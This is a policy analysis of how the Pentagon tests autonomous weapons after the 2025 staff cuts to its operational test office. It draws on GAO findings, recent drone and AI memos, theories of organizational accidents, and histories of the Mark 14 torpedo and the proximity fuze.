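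The Pentagon's test office has no delivery date to meet. Its staff approve the test plans of the programs they oversee, watch the tests and report the results to the defense secretary and Congress. They can also object when a proposed test is too easy. In one case GAO described, the Army planned to test a self-propelled howitzer in conditions that didn't match how troops would probably use it. In another, the office wanted the Navy to test a destroyer's defenses on an unmanned ship, because firing supersonic missiles at a ship with people aboard is too dangerous. Earlier trials on an unmanned ship had exposed faults that more cautious tests could not have found.

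The office decided that the official requirements for several programs did not measure mission success. The requirements for an autonomous drone could have a similar problem if they covered how many tanks it recognizes but not how many buses it attacks.

Outside testers get little credit when a weapon arrives early, so they may ask for more testing than a commander would want. That's a good reason to have them judge the evidence and let somebody else decide whether to field the weapon.

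### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected how quickly the military could deploy weapons. According to Military Times, the office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. The order left it with about 46: 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

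Hegseth also put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to run it. Contracting officers had seven days to end all contractor support. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, but the deputy secretary would review the request. POGO points out that contractors had traditionally filled gaps in the staff's expertise, so the office lost both its staff and the people who would usually have covered for them.

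Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year. The office's budget was about $377 million, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. Cutting 52 civilian jobs would save only $13 million, even at $250,000 each. Most of the rest probably came from outside work, including technical analysis by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that also managed the Pentagon's raw test data. The institute's president told staff that the Pentagon was "terminating all IDA tasks" for the test office.

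### What GAO found a year later

GAO reviewed the results in June 2026. It found that the contract stoppage had disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. The number of authorized civilian posts had partly recovered by then, from 30 in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026, about half the original number. These are the figures that GAO gives for each part of the office:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
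|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the office's original size differ. A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) gives 126 civilian posts before the order, but the same figure of 30 after it.

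The cyber team is almost back to its old size, but the land team has regained only one of the 15 posts it lost. The land team would probably oversee many of the Army's drones and ground robots.

The office also cut the number of programs it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had overseen 348 in 2010. Much of the recent drop came in August 2025. On August 5, the Pentagon told Senator Warren that the list included 251 programs, and two days later the office posted a new list without 94 of them, according to an October letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). That would leave 157 programs rather than 173, so GAO may count them differently. The programs the office dropped include the Army's planned long-range assault aircraft and several missile-warning programs.

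Staff cuts may not explain the whole reduction. GAO says that "different factors" contributed to the office's decisions. For example, programs normally leave the list after approval for full production, though 94 are unlikely to have reached that point in the same week.

Even with fewer programs on the list, each person has more to do. The air, naval, space and land teams had about four programs for each civilian post before the cuts and about six in January 2026. For several weeks in the summer of 2025, after the posts were cut but before the list was shortened, they had about 15. These numbers are rough because they leave out military staff and include some administrative posts.

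Staff told GAO that they were covering more programs, working in fields they did not know well, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The fast routes to fielding rely on shortfalls being documented, because troops can work around a fault only if they know about it.

These warnings come mostly from the office's remaining staff, who have an interest in making it bigger. A year is also too short to show how many faulty weapons got through. But the reported mismatch between the staff's expertise and the programs they review is specific enough to take seriously. A ship specialist reviewing a drone's target-recognition tests might not notice that all the test images came from the same week of clear weather.

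Oversight of middle tier programs was already limited. Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase it, but by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs, according to GAO figures in the 2026 letter. Most of these programs therefore have no outside tester assigned, and staff in the office fear that services could use the middle tier to avoid tests.

### The case for a smaller office

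Hegseth's main argument was that the test office duplicated other work. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes the Pentagon as saying the change would remove "redundancy in the defense acquisition system". According to DefenseScoop, Hegseth said the purpose of the change was "that warfighters get what they need faster". The services already have their own agencies to plan and run operational tests. If those agencies do good work, the Pentagon might get more from another test range than from another person reviewing test plans.

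A second check is redundant only if it finds the same faults as the first. Suppose a service's testers report 80 of 100 serious faults, and outside reviewers would report the same 80 plus 10 of the other 20. Eight of every nine faults the reviewers report would be duplicates, but removing the reviewers would still double the number of unreported faults, from 10 to 20.

The two checks can produce different results, as they did when the Army's evaluators rated two versions of the MRAP suitable with limitations and the test office found them unsuitable. The services may also be doing less testing themselves. A question in the 2026 letter refers to the services "reducing their test and evaluation capabilities".

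The suspension kits for MRAPs cost about $205 million, so the office would have to prevent about three retrofits of that size every two years to justify $300 million a year through savings alone. That is a demanding standard, although it doesn't count any lives the office saves.

The evidence that the office delays weapons is weaker. For its 2015 report, GAO asked service officials which programs had significant disputes with the office. They named 42 of the 454 programs the office had overseen in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, or about 9 percent. GAO studied ten of the most serious disputes and found that three had considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule. It judged that the office had valid concerns in all ten.

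A 2011 independent assessment ordered by the Pentagon's acquisition chief found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned costs or delays. The test office's own study of 78 programs that year put the average cost of operational testing at about 1 percent of total program cost.

The exceptions involved high costs or delays. The Navy's unmanned test ship would have cost an estimated $320 million to $470 million, though the Navy might have recovered about $230 million by reusing the equipment. An explosive shock test of a new aircraft carrier could have delayed its deployment by one to six months. Officials also complained that approvals took too long and that the office's senior staff sometimes rejected plans that junior staff had accepted.

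GAO's review is good evidence that the office rarely caused serious trouble for large programs, especially since the services themselves picked the disputes. It is weaker evidence about drones, because a month's delay could use up a third of the useful life of a drone design that the enemy can counter in three months, while it hardly matters to an aircraft carrier that takes years to build. That is a good reason to approve small programs faster, but not to cut the office's staff, because reviewers with more programs each would probably take longer over each one.

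### Moving decisions toward buyers and users

Since 2025 Hegseth has also given the people who buy and use weapons more control over testing.

#### The July 2025 drone memo

On July 10, 2025, Hegseth signed *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a memo that shares its title with the CSIS study of Ukraine's drones. It allows colonels and officers of equal rank to buy, test, and train with small drones. They may also test small autonomous drones in controlled environments, but only "non-lethal" ones, which excludes armed drones. After testing, the first general in the same chain of command may approve large purchases.

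Hegseth wrote that, across the military, "operational testing must accelerate, streamline, and standardize safe weaponization of UAS for scale." He also told the services to "modify or delete all internal policies overregulating procurement, testing, training, and fielding" of small drones, so they have to decide which of their own policies overregulate testing.

A colonel whose soldiers will depend on a drone has more reason than most buyers to find out whether it crashes, but is less likely to hear about attacks on the wrong target. The memo would also improve testing by ordering the services to pay for tests of small drones and to designate at least three national ranges for drone training. At least one range must include areas over water, where testers could try drones against ships.

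The plans for software updates are more worrying. Hegseth wants data from each day's flights to feed "nightly model retraining and modification". If a unit flew a new version every morning and ran five live trials a day, five trials without a failure would show, with 90 percent confidence, only that the day's version was at least 63 percent reliable. The memo allows updates within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a commander's approval. A cybersecurity check can find malicious code, but it won't show whether the retrained software now mistakes ambulances for troop carriers.

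The memo also says superiors should rate contracting officers and program executives by "speed of delivery, flexibility, and responsiveness", but it doesn't list reliability.

#### The November 2025 overhaul

In November Hegseth announced broader changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* has a section called "Reduce Test Oversight", which aims to "decrease the number of bureaucratic test managers" and "increase the number of actual testers". Another section promises "new, better, and more test equipment, ranges, and people".

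More ranges and testers would help, as they did in the MRAP program. But the test office is an obvious target for anyone looking to cut managers, because its staff review other people's tests. A tester on a range may see a drone attack a dummy bus, but it takes someone with more authority to make sure Congress hears about it.

According to a draft memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2025), the principle behind the overhaul is to put decision makers "as close as possible to program execution". This makes sense for choosing between two batteries, but people close to a program are less independent when they judge whether its tests were adequate.

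#### The January 2026 AI strategy

The Department of War's January AI strategy (2026) lists "test and evaluation and certification" among several areas in which officials must "eliminate blockers". Taken literally, this could mean removing obstacles to testing, such as a long wait for a range. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth counts testing rules among the obstacles. He was similarly ambiguous in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, saying that the department would treat barriers to testing and other work as "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers."

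The strategy also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The board can't waive laws, such as the one that requires operational tests before full production of a major system. But most of the testing rules written specifically for autonomous weapons come from the Pentagon's own policies. These rules include keeping some test data secret from developers and retesting after software changes. The strategy leaves open whether the board may waive the directive on autonomous weapons. If it can, it's also unclear whether the law that requires notifying Congress of waivers under the directive would apply.

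Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system does what people intend. The claim may be true of many systems, but he applies it to all of them in advance. In the earlier calculation of delay against faults, waiting became the better choice when the fault was made four times as harmful.

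#### The drone portfolio manager

The manager who has been in charge of buying most unmanned systems since June 2026 also oversees their operational tests. The Department of War memo that created the job gives the manager influence over what others learn about the results. The manager decides which information about these systems to classify and leads discussions with Congress about the programs. Other senior officials must coordinate with the manager before they talk to Congress about how the systems perform in tests. The manager's staff are exempt from hiring freezes and personnel cuts, while the test office's staff are not.

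As a check, the memo requires the manager to brief the deputy secretary every quarter on "operational test outcomes". The deputy secretary works outside the manager's office but chairs the board that directs it, and shares the manager's interest in seeing drones arrive on time.

A newer group under the manager combines even more of these jobs. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*, reports that the task force will improve first-person-view attack drones, help develop standards for them and assist with their combat evaluations. Replicator's successor group now also belongs to a joint task force that reports to the portfolio manager. Engineers and evaluators who work together can fix faults quickly, as they did at Aberdeen, but somebody outside the group should still decide whether the finished drone passed.

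#### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new four-star command for drones and robotic weapons on September 30, 2026. He said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is planning the command, which would have "service-like authorities" and should start operating by October 1, 2027.

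Officers who buy drones and then fight with them would have good reason to avoid models that crash, but they would also be judging their own purchases. A service has an operational test agency separate from the office that buys its weapons, and the new command would need a similar agency if it gets a service's powers. Neither of Vincent's reports on the command mentions a plan for one.

Congress may still be able to influence this. According to Vincent, the planners have until December 31, 2026 to discuss the command's proposed buying powers with lawmakers. The planning memo states that if Congress does not pass the legislation the planners want, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

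### Congress's response

Members of both parties criticized the cuts to the test office. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in June 2025 that the cuts would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy", as CBS News reported. A Senate report included a request for GAO to investigate. Congress then used section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 to require the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. In their 2026 letter, Senator Warren and other members of the armed services committees argue that the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement.

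The letter also complains that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts, and that by July 31, 2026 it had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website. Those reports let the public learn, for example, how often the MRAP Dash broke down. The law quoted in the letter requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report, and the signers say Congress also intended the public to see it.

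Some of the criticism goes too far. The 2025 letter says that the test office found faults in MRAPs that manufacturers could then correct, and that this saved more than 2,000 lives. But the military estimated that the vehicles themselves saved a little over 2,000 lives in Afghanistan, and nobody has shown how many of those depended on the office's findings. The letter also repeats press reports that the cuts were retaliation for adding the Golden Dome missile defense program to the oversight list, but offers no direct evidence.

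More money would not necessarily bring drones under the office's oversight, because the law requires the office to oversee major programs but lets it choose which smaller ones to add. GAO therefore asked whether Congress should explicitly require some form of oversight for middle tier and other non-major programs.

Even at its old size, the office could not have reviewed hundreds of drone models one at a time, but it could check a sample. The July 2025 memo already takes this approach to supply chains, with a Pentagon contracting agency sampling approved suppliers to confirm that they meet legal requirements, which Hegseth called a "trust-but-verify system". An outside team could pick drones at random and test their target recognition on scenes the developers have never seen. Each check might take a few days, and deliveries could continue unless the drone failed. If the team tested one model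 in ten each year, a company that hid a fault would usually get away with it that year, so the penalty for hiding one would have to be severe.

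## Judging whether insistence on reliability survives

Outside checks would matter less if commanders refused weapons that don't work. An organization with a culture of reliability habitually reports and fixes faults and refuses to depend on unproven equipment. Some experts expect these habits to keep unreliable autonomous weapons out of service even when a military is in a hurry.

### The argument from self-interest

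Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, is a leading proponent of this view. He told Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries." The full argument has four steps:

1. When a weapon misbehaves, commanders lose battles and soldiers.
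2. Commanders find out which weapons misbehave.
3. They refuse those weapons or insist on repairs.
4. Militaries therefore won't field unreliable autonomous weapons widely.

Horowitz doesn't spell out the second step, but the argument needs it. He offers some evidence for the conclusion. About 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, including the Phalanx, a gun that can shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Horowitz (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that doubts about whether testers can fully validate AI are already a key obstacle to the American military adopting it.

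The record of older weapons is only modest evidence about newer ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that earlier autonomous systems were more bounded and militaries are now using machine learning in a wider range of operations. A Phalanx has to recognize something flying fast toward its own ship, which is much easier than finding a tank among farm vehicles.

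Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, is more worried. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he agrees that militaries have strong reasons to want robust weapons, but fears that competition could cause a "race to the bottom" on safety. If China fields a drone swarm, waiting becomes more dangerous for the United States, so American officials cut tests. Chinese officials then see the new American drones and cut their own tests. Neither side gains an advantage, and both end up with drones that fail more often.

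#### Whether misbehaving weapons hurt commanders

The first step holds for a drone that crashes or attacks friendly troops. It is weaker for a drone that hits a bus behind enemy lines, because the commander doesn't lose the battle or any soldiers. Horowitz says that unsafe weapons "by definition" don't work well, but a brigade might still be very satisfied with a drone that destroys nine tanks and one bus. He also notes that the law makes people responsible for any use of force. This gives commanders another reason to avoid hitting the bus, but only if someone finds out what hit it.

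Militaries also tolerate considerable danger to their own people. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and that accidents caused nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the force. He cites the Navy's submarine force as an exception. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created a safety program called SUBSAFE, and its submarines have had very few serious accidents since. This is good evidence that a military can insist on reliability for decades. But the incentive may be weaker for drones, because a faulty drone may not endanger its operator, whereas a hull failure kills a submarine's crew.

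#### Whether commanders know

Horowitz himself gives a good reason to doubt the second step. He describes a life cycle in which people first expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for its errors. Later the technology improves, but people who remember the early failures trust it too little. If he's right, commanders are most likely to accept an unreliable weapon when it is new, which is also when a rushed program delivers it.

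The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, shows how little the users may know. According to Scharre, schedule pressure led the program to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. Vortex ring state caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The program's manager later said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could. The program left the other 70 tests undone even though the people aboard had every reason to want a reliable aircraft.

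#### Whether commanders can refuse

The people who depend on a weapon often don't choose it. Horowitz acknowledges in a footnote that cautious militaries may clash with governments that want AI quickly. He also told Schneider that the procedures, training and incentives that restrain troops don't necessarily apply to senior leaders. He was talking about leaders who trust AI advice too much, but senior leaders also set the deadlines for buying weapons.

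In war, a commander may accept a weapon because there is nothing better. Horowitz considers an autonomous weapon ready when it is at least as good as existing ones. A unit whose drones all fail under jamming could reasonably accept one that works a third of the time.

Horowitz also finds it reassuring that militaries are conservative, but a military can be slow overall and still rush its testing. Scharre gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years from concept to first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight. A senior Pentagon official later called that decision "acquisition malpractice".

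#### Whether other militaries will do the same

Even if the United States rejects unreliable weapons, its opponents may not. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, argues that new military technology soon spreads to countries that probably have lower safety standards and spend less on safety. He thinks the United States should expect and plan for accidents, because deterrence discourages attacks but doesn't prevent accidents.

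Horowitz partly agrees. He told Schneider that an unreliable drone swarm might be a concern with some militaries, though he isn't very worried about the American one. In his article on nuclear weapons, he argues that a country confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to take risks with AI. The same reasoning suggests that a military expecting to lose a war would accept less reliable drones.

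In his testimony to Congress, CNAS's *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), Scharre supported Replicator and said that "speed is now essential." He and Horowitz both want the military to adopt autonomy, and both think pressure can lead to bad decisions. They disagree mainly about how well American institutions will resist that pressure. Horowitz's argument seems sound as a claim about what commanders want, but it depends heavily on what they know and what other weapons they have.

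### What theories of organizations predict

Researchers who study accidents disagree about whether good habits can keep a dangerous technology safe. *Machine Failing* traces much of the scholarship on military technology accidents to a debate between two schools, one that studies highly reliable organizations and one that considers some accidents inevitable.

#### High-reliability organizations

The optimistic school began by studying organizations that do dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* mentions a classic study by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of an aircraft carrier, where sailors launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck close to fuel and bombs. The researchers found that several people watch for the same mistake, crews train constantly, and whoever knows most makes the decisions in an emergency. Even the lowest-ranking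 sailor on deck can stop flight operations.

This theory predicts that reliability can survive urgency if the habits already exist. Carrier crews work fast every day, but they learn by repeating the same work many times, and they see at once when a landing goes wrong. A drone unit that receives new software every two weeks has less chance to learn how the software fails, and it may never see what the drone hit.

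#### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

Urgency tends to increase both complexity and coupling. A hurried program may connect products from several companies before anyone has tested them together, which adds complexity. Removing human approval to save time tightens the coupling. Perrow's theory therefore predicts that more testing would reduce accidents in a rushed drone swarm but never eliminate them. It applies less well to a single, unconnected drone that follows one target.

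Scharre gives the example of trading programs in financial markets, which can react to one another in milliseconds and cause a "flash crash", in which prices suddenly plunge. Regulators respond with circuit breakers that halt trading for a set time. Two opposing drone swarms could also trigger each other, but no regulator can order both sides to stop.

#### Sagan's nuclear near-accidents

In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's fit the evidence better. He found that safety measures could create new dangers, and that organizations often failed to learn from close calls because people feared blame.

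One of Sagan's cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American forces were on high alert but not at war. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also went to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned it into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

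If Sagan is right, urgency makes both weapons and safety measures less dependable. The Patriot's standby rule, which contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, is an example.

#### How deviations become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but the shuttles kept coming back, so engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that most of the people involved were following NASA's rules.

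A run of successes can be weak evidence that a fault is harmless. The space shuttle flew 24 missions before the Challenger disaster. If a fault has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a disaster on each flight, there is still a 29 percent chance that 24 flights in a row will be safe.

Vaughan's theory predicts that officials under time pressure will keep lowering the standard without noticing. Suppose an unarmed drone's software labels a bus as a truck during a trial. The team records the error, has no time to fix it and flies again. After ten harmless repetitions, the error becomes a "known issue", and someone approves the drone for combat, perhaps with all the forms filled in correctly.

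Vaughan's theory is probably the most useful of these for judging a single rushed program, because an inspector can check whether the limits on acceptable errors have changed. Perrow's is more useful for deciding whether to connect many weapons to each other.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main American submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War. Its secret new exploder, the device that sets off the warhead, could sense a ship's magnetic field and detonate the warhead beneath the hull. The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* counts only two live tests of this exploder before the war, both in 1926. One torpedo ran under an old submarine without sinking it, and the other sank it. An exploder that worked only 10 percent of the time would succeed at least once in two shots 19 percent of the time.

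Rowland and Boyd (1953), in *Torpedoes*, a chapter of an official Navy history, describe how other tests hid the faults. The Navy fitted torpedoes for practice shots with heads that made them float so they could be recovered. As the real warheads grew heavier, these practice heads became less and less like them. The instrument that recorded a torpedo's depth had the same kind of error as the device that controlled the depth, so the two agreed even though both were wrong. Testers sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, which gave different results, but they trusted the instrument.

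The Navy had warnings. In a 1938 exercise, half of the torpedoes fired by one group of destroyers failed, and many surfaced covered in mud from the seabed. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for them, sent an officer who paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance. A year later, a visiting physicist told the bureau that its engineers weren't testing the exploder properly. The bureau ordered changes, but they were not enough. It also kept the exploder secret from the fleet until 1941, so the people who would use it could not find its faults.

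#### Two years of wartime repairs

Submarine captains soon reported that perfect shots were missing their targets. The bureau at first blamed the captains, according to Cox's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (2017), and the Navy removed some of them from command. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire a torpedo, set to run at ten feet, into a net. *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, from the Council of American Ambassadors, says the torpedo cut the net at 25 feet. The bureau rejected the result because of how the testers had balanced the torpedo, but on August 1 it accepted that Mark 14s ran about ten feet too deep.

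Correcting the depth exposed another fault. Torpedoes reached the right part of the ship's magnetic field, but many exploded too early. Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered crews to switch off the magnetic feature in the summer of 1943. Torpedoes then hit ships without exploding, because a direct impact could jam the firing pin. The submarine Tinosa fired 15 at one tanker, and only the first two salvos exploded. Lockwood's men reproduced the fault by firing torpedoes at a cliff. By early 1944, more than two years into the war, the Mark 14 was very reliable.

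Combat reports had been poor evidence throughout. Some captains secretly switched off the exploder against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. In mid-1943 a submarine command reported nine failures of the contact exploder in more than 1,800 shots, or half a percent, which Rowland and Boyd say was inaccurate. Crews also overestimated their successes. Defense Media Network reports that American submarine crews in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed to have sunk 211 ships, a number later cut to 109 on the basis of Japanese records. That correction raised the number of torpedoes used per ship sunk from about seven to about 13.

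The bureau's defenders have a point. The bureau received favorable statistics, and its engineers were designing better exploders during the war. Rowland and Boyd attribute its slowness to misplaced confidence rather than a cover-up, though the bureau had created much of that confidence by testing so little.

A restriction on another torpedo also did harm because nobody had tested the restriction properly. The Navy told pilots to fly low and slow when dropping the Mark 13 torpedo to protect its machinery, which exposed them to enemy fire. After the Battle of Midway, tests showed that torpedoes dropped this way hit the water at a flat angle and suffered more damage, so the rule had made them less reliable.

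The Mark 14 is a difficult case for the argument from self-interest. Submariners wanted a reliable torpedo as badly as anyone could. They eventually forced the Navy to fix the Mark 14, as Horowitz would expect, but they had to keep using it until then.

### The proximity fuze

The proximity fuze uses reflected radio waves to detonate an anti-aircraft shell when it passes near an aircraft. American scientists began work on it in August 1940 under the physicist Merle Tuve. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze*, a complete fuze first worked in a test firing in September 1941. The fuze first destroyed a Japanese plane on January 5, 1943, less than two and a half years after the work began.

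Tuve's team made the tests more realistic as the fuze improved. They first fired shells that reacted to the surface of the water, then hung a full-scale aircraft target from a balloon. In August 1942 a cruiser fired at three radio-controlled drones over Chesapeake Bay and destroyed them all on the first day.

Testing continued after production began. In October 1942 the Navy received 500 fuzes a day in California and flew 10 percent of them to a proving ground in Virginia. If the success rate had fallen from 50 percent to 30, a day's sample of 50 would have produced about 15 successes instead of 25, so testers would probably have noticed within a day or two. The program also set aside two million vacuum tubes that one company had already made, because their quality was poor.

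NavWeaps lists rules that Tuve posted for his staff, telling them to save time rather than money and to aim for "an 80 percent job" because they had no time for perfection. He said a "D" was good enough in wartime, but an "F" was "fatal". He also held the laboratory morally responsible for the fuze through its use in battle. Three of the laboratory's scientists received Navy commissions and went to the Pacific with the first shipment.

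The program set a much stricter limit on muzzle explosions than on other failures. The Bureau of Ordnance, which had tested the torpedo so badly, required a 50 percent success rate before the fuze could move to production. But the limit for shells exploding at the gun's muzzle was one in a million. Showing with 90 percent confidence that the fuze met this limit would have taken about 2.3 million test firings without an accident. Instead, engineers built in safety switches and tested those. They spun samples to imitate the shell's flight, handled others roughly and checked them with X-rays.

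Autonomous weapons need a similar distinction between mission failures and attacks on the wrong target. But the fuze program had a selfish reason to be strict, because a muzzle burst would kill its own side's gunners.

#### Urgency or missing feedback

The comparison suggests that missing feedback does more damage than urgency. The Navy had almost two decades of peace in which to test the torpedo's exploder and used them badly, while the fuze team tested constantly despite being in a desperate hurry. Cox reports that the Japanese navy fired torpedoes at real target ships before the war, and that its torpedoes were reliable. So a navy can test well in peacetime if it is willing to pay for it.

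The fuze was highly secret too, so secrecy doesn't explain the difference. At first the Allies used it only over the sea, where the enemy could not recover a dud, but they still let the people who needed to test it do so.

Two cases can't settle the question. A torpedo cost about $10,000 at the time, which made live tests hard to afford on a peacetime budget, while the fuze program had wartime money and fired ordinary shells. Urgency can also cause faults directly. A new factory in Illinois, rushing to build the Mark 15 torpedo for surface ships, had to replace scarce cadmium with zinc, which corroded and clogged the machinery. Crews complained almost immediately, and the Navy recalled the torpedoes even though the war was at a critical stage. The V-22 program, also under pressure to move quickly, cut the tests that would have provided this kind of feedback.

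The fuze was also easier to test than an autonomous weapon. A shell either explodes near the aircraft or doesn't, and different aircraft reflect radio waves in much the same way, whereas testers have to try target-recognition software on many different vehicles.

### War and near-war

Officials often give the same reasons for haste in a war as in a near-war period, when forces are arming urgently but not yet fighting, even though the two situations call for different decisions.

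In a war, people die while they wait for a weapon, and commanders can count those deaths. Troops also discover many mission failures within days. Under these conditions, fielding a partly tested drone can make sense, particularly if the unit already faces constant danger and engineers can send repairs quickly. Combat reports don't guarantee a quick repair, as the Mark 14 torpedo shows, but the reports on that torpedo gave Lockwood the evidence he needed to begin his own tests.

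In a near-war period, the benefit of early delivery depends on whether fighting starts before the tests finish, which the rule for weighing delay against faults takes into account. There are no combat reports, so a drone can sit in a warehouse for two years with a fault that its first day of fighting would have revealed. Commanders also can't tell how the enemy will jam it, since a sensible enemy saves its best methods for the war.

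Wrong-target attacks matter even more. Before the fighting starts, no target is legitimate, so every attack is on the wrong target. *Machine Failing* says that an accident at sea could be one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China.

Even a very low error rate may be too high. Suppose that 40 armed drone boats each pass one Chinese ship a day, and that each pass carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistaken attack. Over two years the boats would make 29,200 passes, and the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 25 percent. Testers would need around 230,000 trials without an error to show a rate that low with 90 percent confidence.

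Scharre thinks the race to the bottom could become most acute in wartime. The pressure probably is greatest then, because people are dying. But a military close to war can make the same mistakes with nobody to point them out, and one of those mistakes could start the war. Commanders might also have little time to contain the damage. CNAS (2021) warns that people could lose control over escalation if combat becomes too fast for them to follow.

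A simple precaution is to keep such boats from attacking without a person's approval until fighting begins. But then, on the first day of a war, jamming cuts the link and crews turn on a mode they have never used. A military should use the waiting period to prepare for that, and could also send out unarmed boats to practice selecting targets among real ships. Near-war is a better time than war for this kind of testing, because there are real ships to observe and nobody is shooting at the testers.

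Rival militaries could also agree on what to do after an accident. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which countries would share information about how they deploy systems that use machine learning. Danzig similarly wants common reporting systems and contingency plans. Such an agreement might stop a mistaken attack from becoming a war, though it wouldn't make a drone boat more reliable.

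### Signs that the culture is holding or failing

A military can lose its insistence on reliability without announcing any change of policy. Inspectors, legislators and officers can watch for these signs:

| What to check | Sign that the culture is holding | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reports | Units report many faults in a new version and fewer as engineers fix them | Units report almost none, although testers found many |
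| People who report faults | Commanders examine the weapon | Commanders blame the crew or remove the officer |
| Fielding decisions | Officials sometimes refuse or delay a weapon | Every weapon passes |
| Postponed tests | Testers finish them by a fixed date | The date keeps moving while deliveries continue |
| Faulty versions | Units stop using them within days | Units keep them because they have nothing else |
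| Acceptable error rate | Officials set it before testing | Officials relax it after seeing the results |

A low number of fault reports can mean that crews are not reporting faults. Suppose testers find a fault in 5 percent of flights, and a unit then reports ten faults in 2,000 flights, when the test rate would predict about 100. Drones are unlikely to have a tenth as many faults at the front as on the test range, so crews are probably not reporting most of them. The submarine command's nine failures in 1,800 shots should have raised the same suspicion. An inspector can check by interviewing crews or watching a sample of flights.

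How the military treats people who complain affects all the other numbers. On a carrier, a junior sailor can stop flights. Naval Submarine League describes Lockwood's decision to test torpedoes himself as a risk to his career, even though he was an admiral. If sergeants expect punishment for reporting that a drone attacked the wrong vehicle, the military's database will record very few such attacks.

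An inspector should also look at how often weapons are refused. The Pentagon's test office found two of the six MRAP versions unsuitable. If a third of new weapons normally have problems that serious, the chance that 12 in a row pass a sound test is under 1 percent. After a long run of approvals, an inspector should first check whether the tests have become easier, though manufacturers may instead have become much better.

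Postponed tests are the easiest sign to check, because an inspector needs only the list of planned tests and the dates. A figure like the V-22's 33 of 103 is hard to justify. Officials can improve the figure by removing tests from the plan, so the inspector should use the original list.

The Mark 15 recall was a good sign, even though recalls look bad in public. A military that never recalls a version of its drone software either has exceptionally good programmers or isn't looking for faults. The speed of a recall also matters. The corrected Patriot software, for example, took ten days to reach Dhahran.

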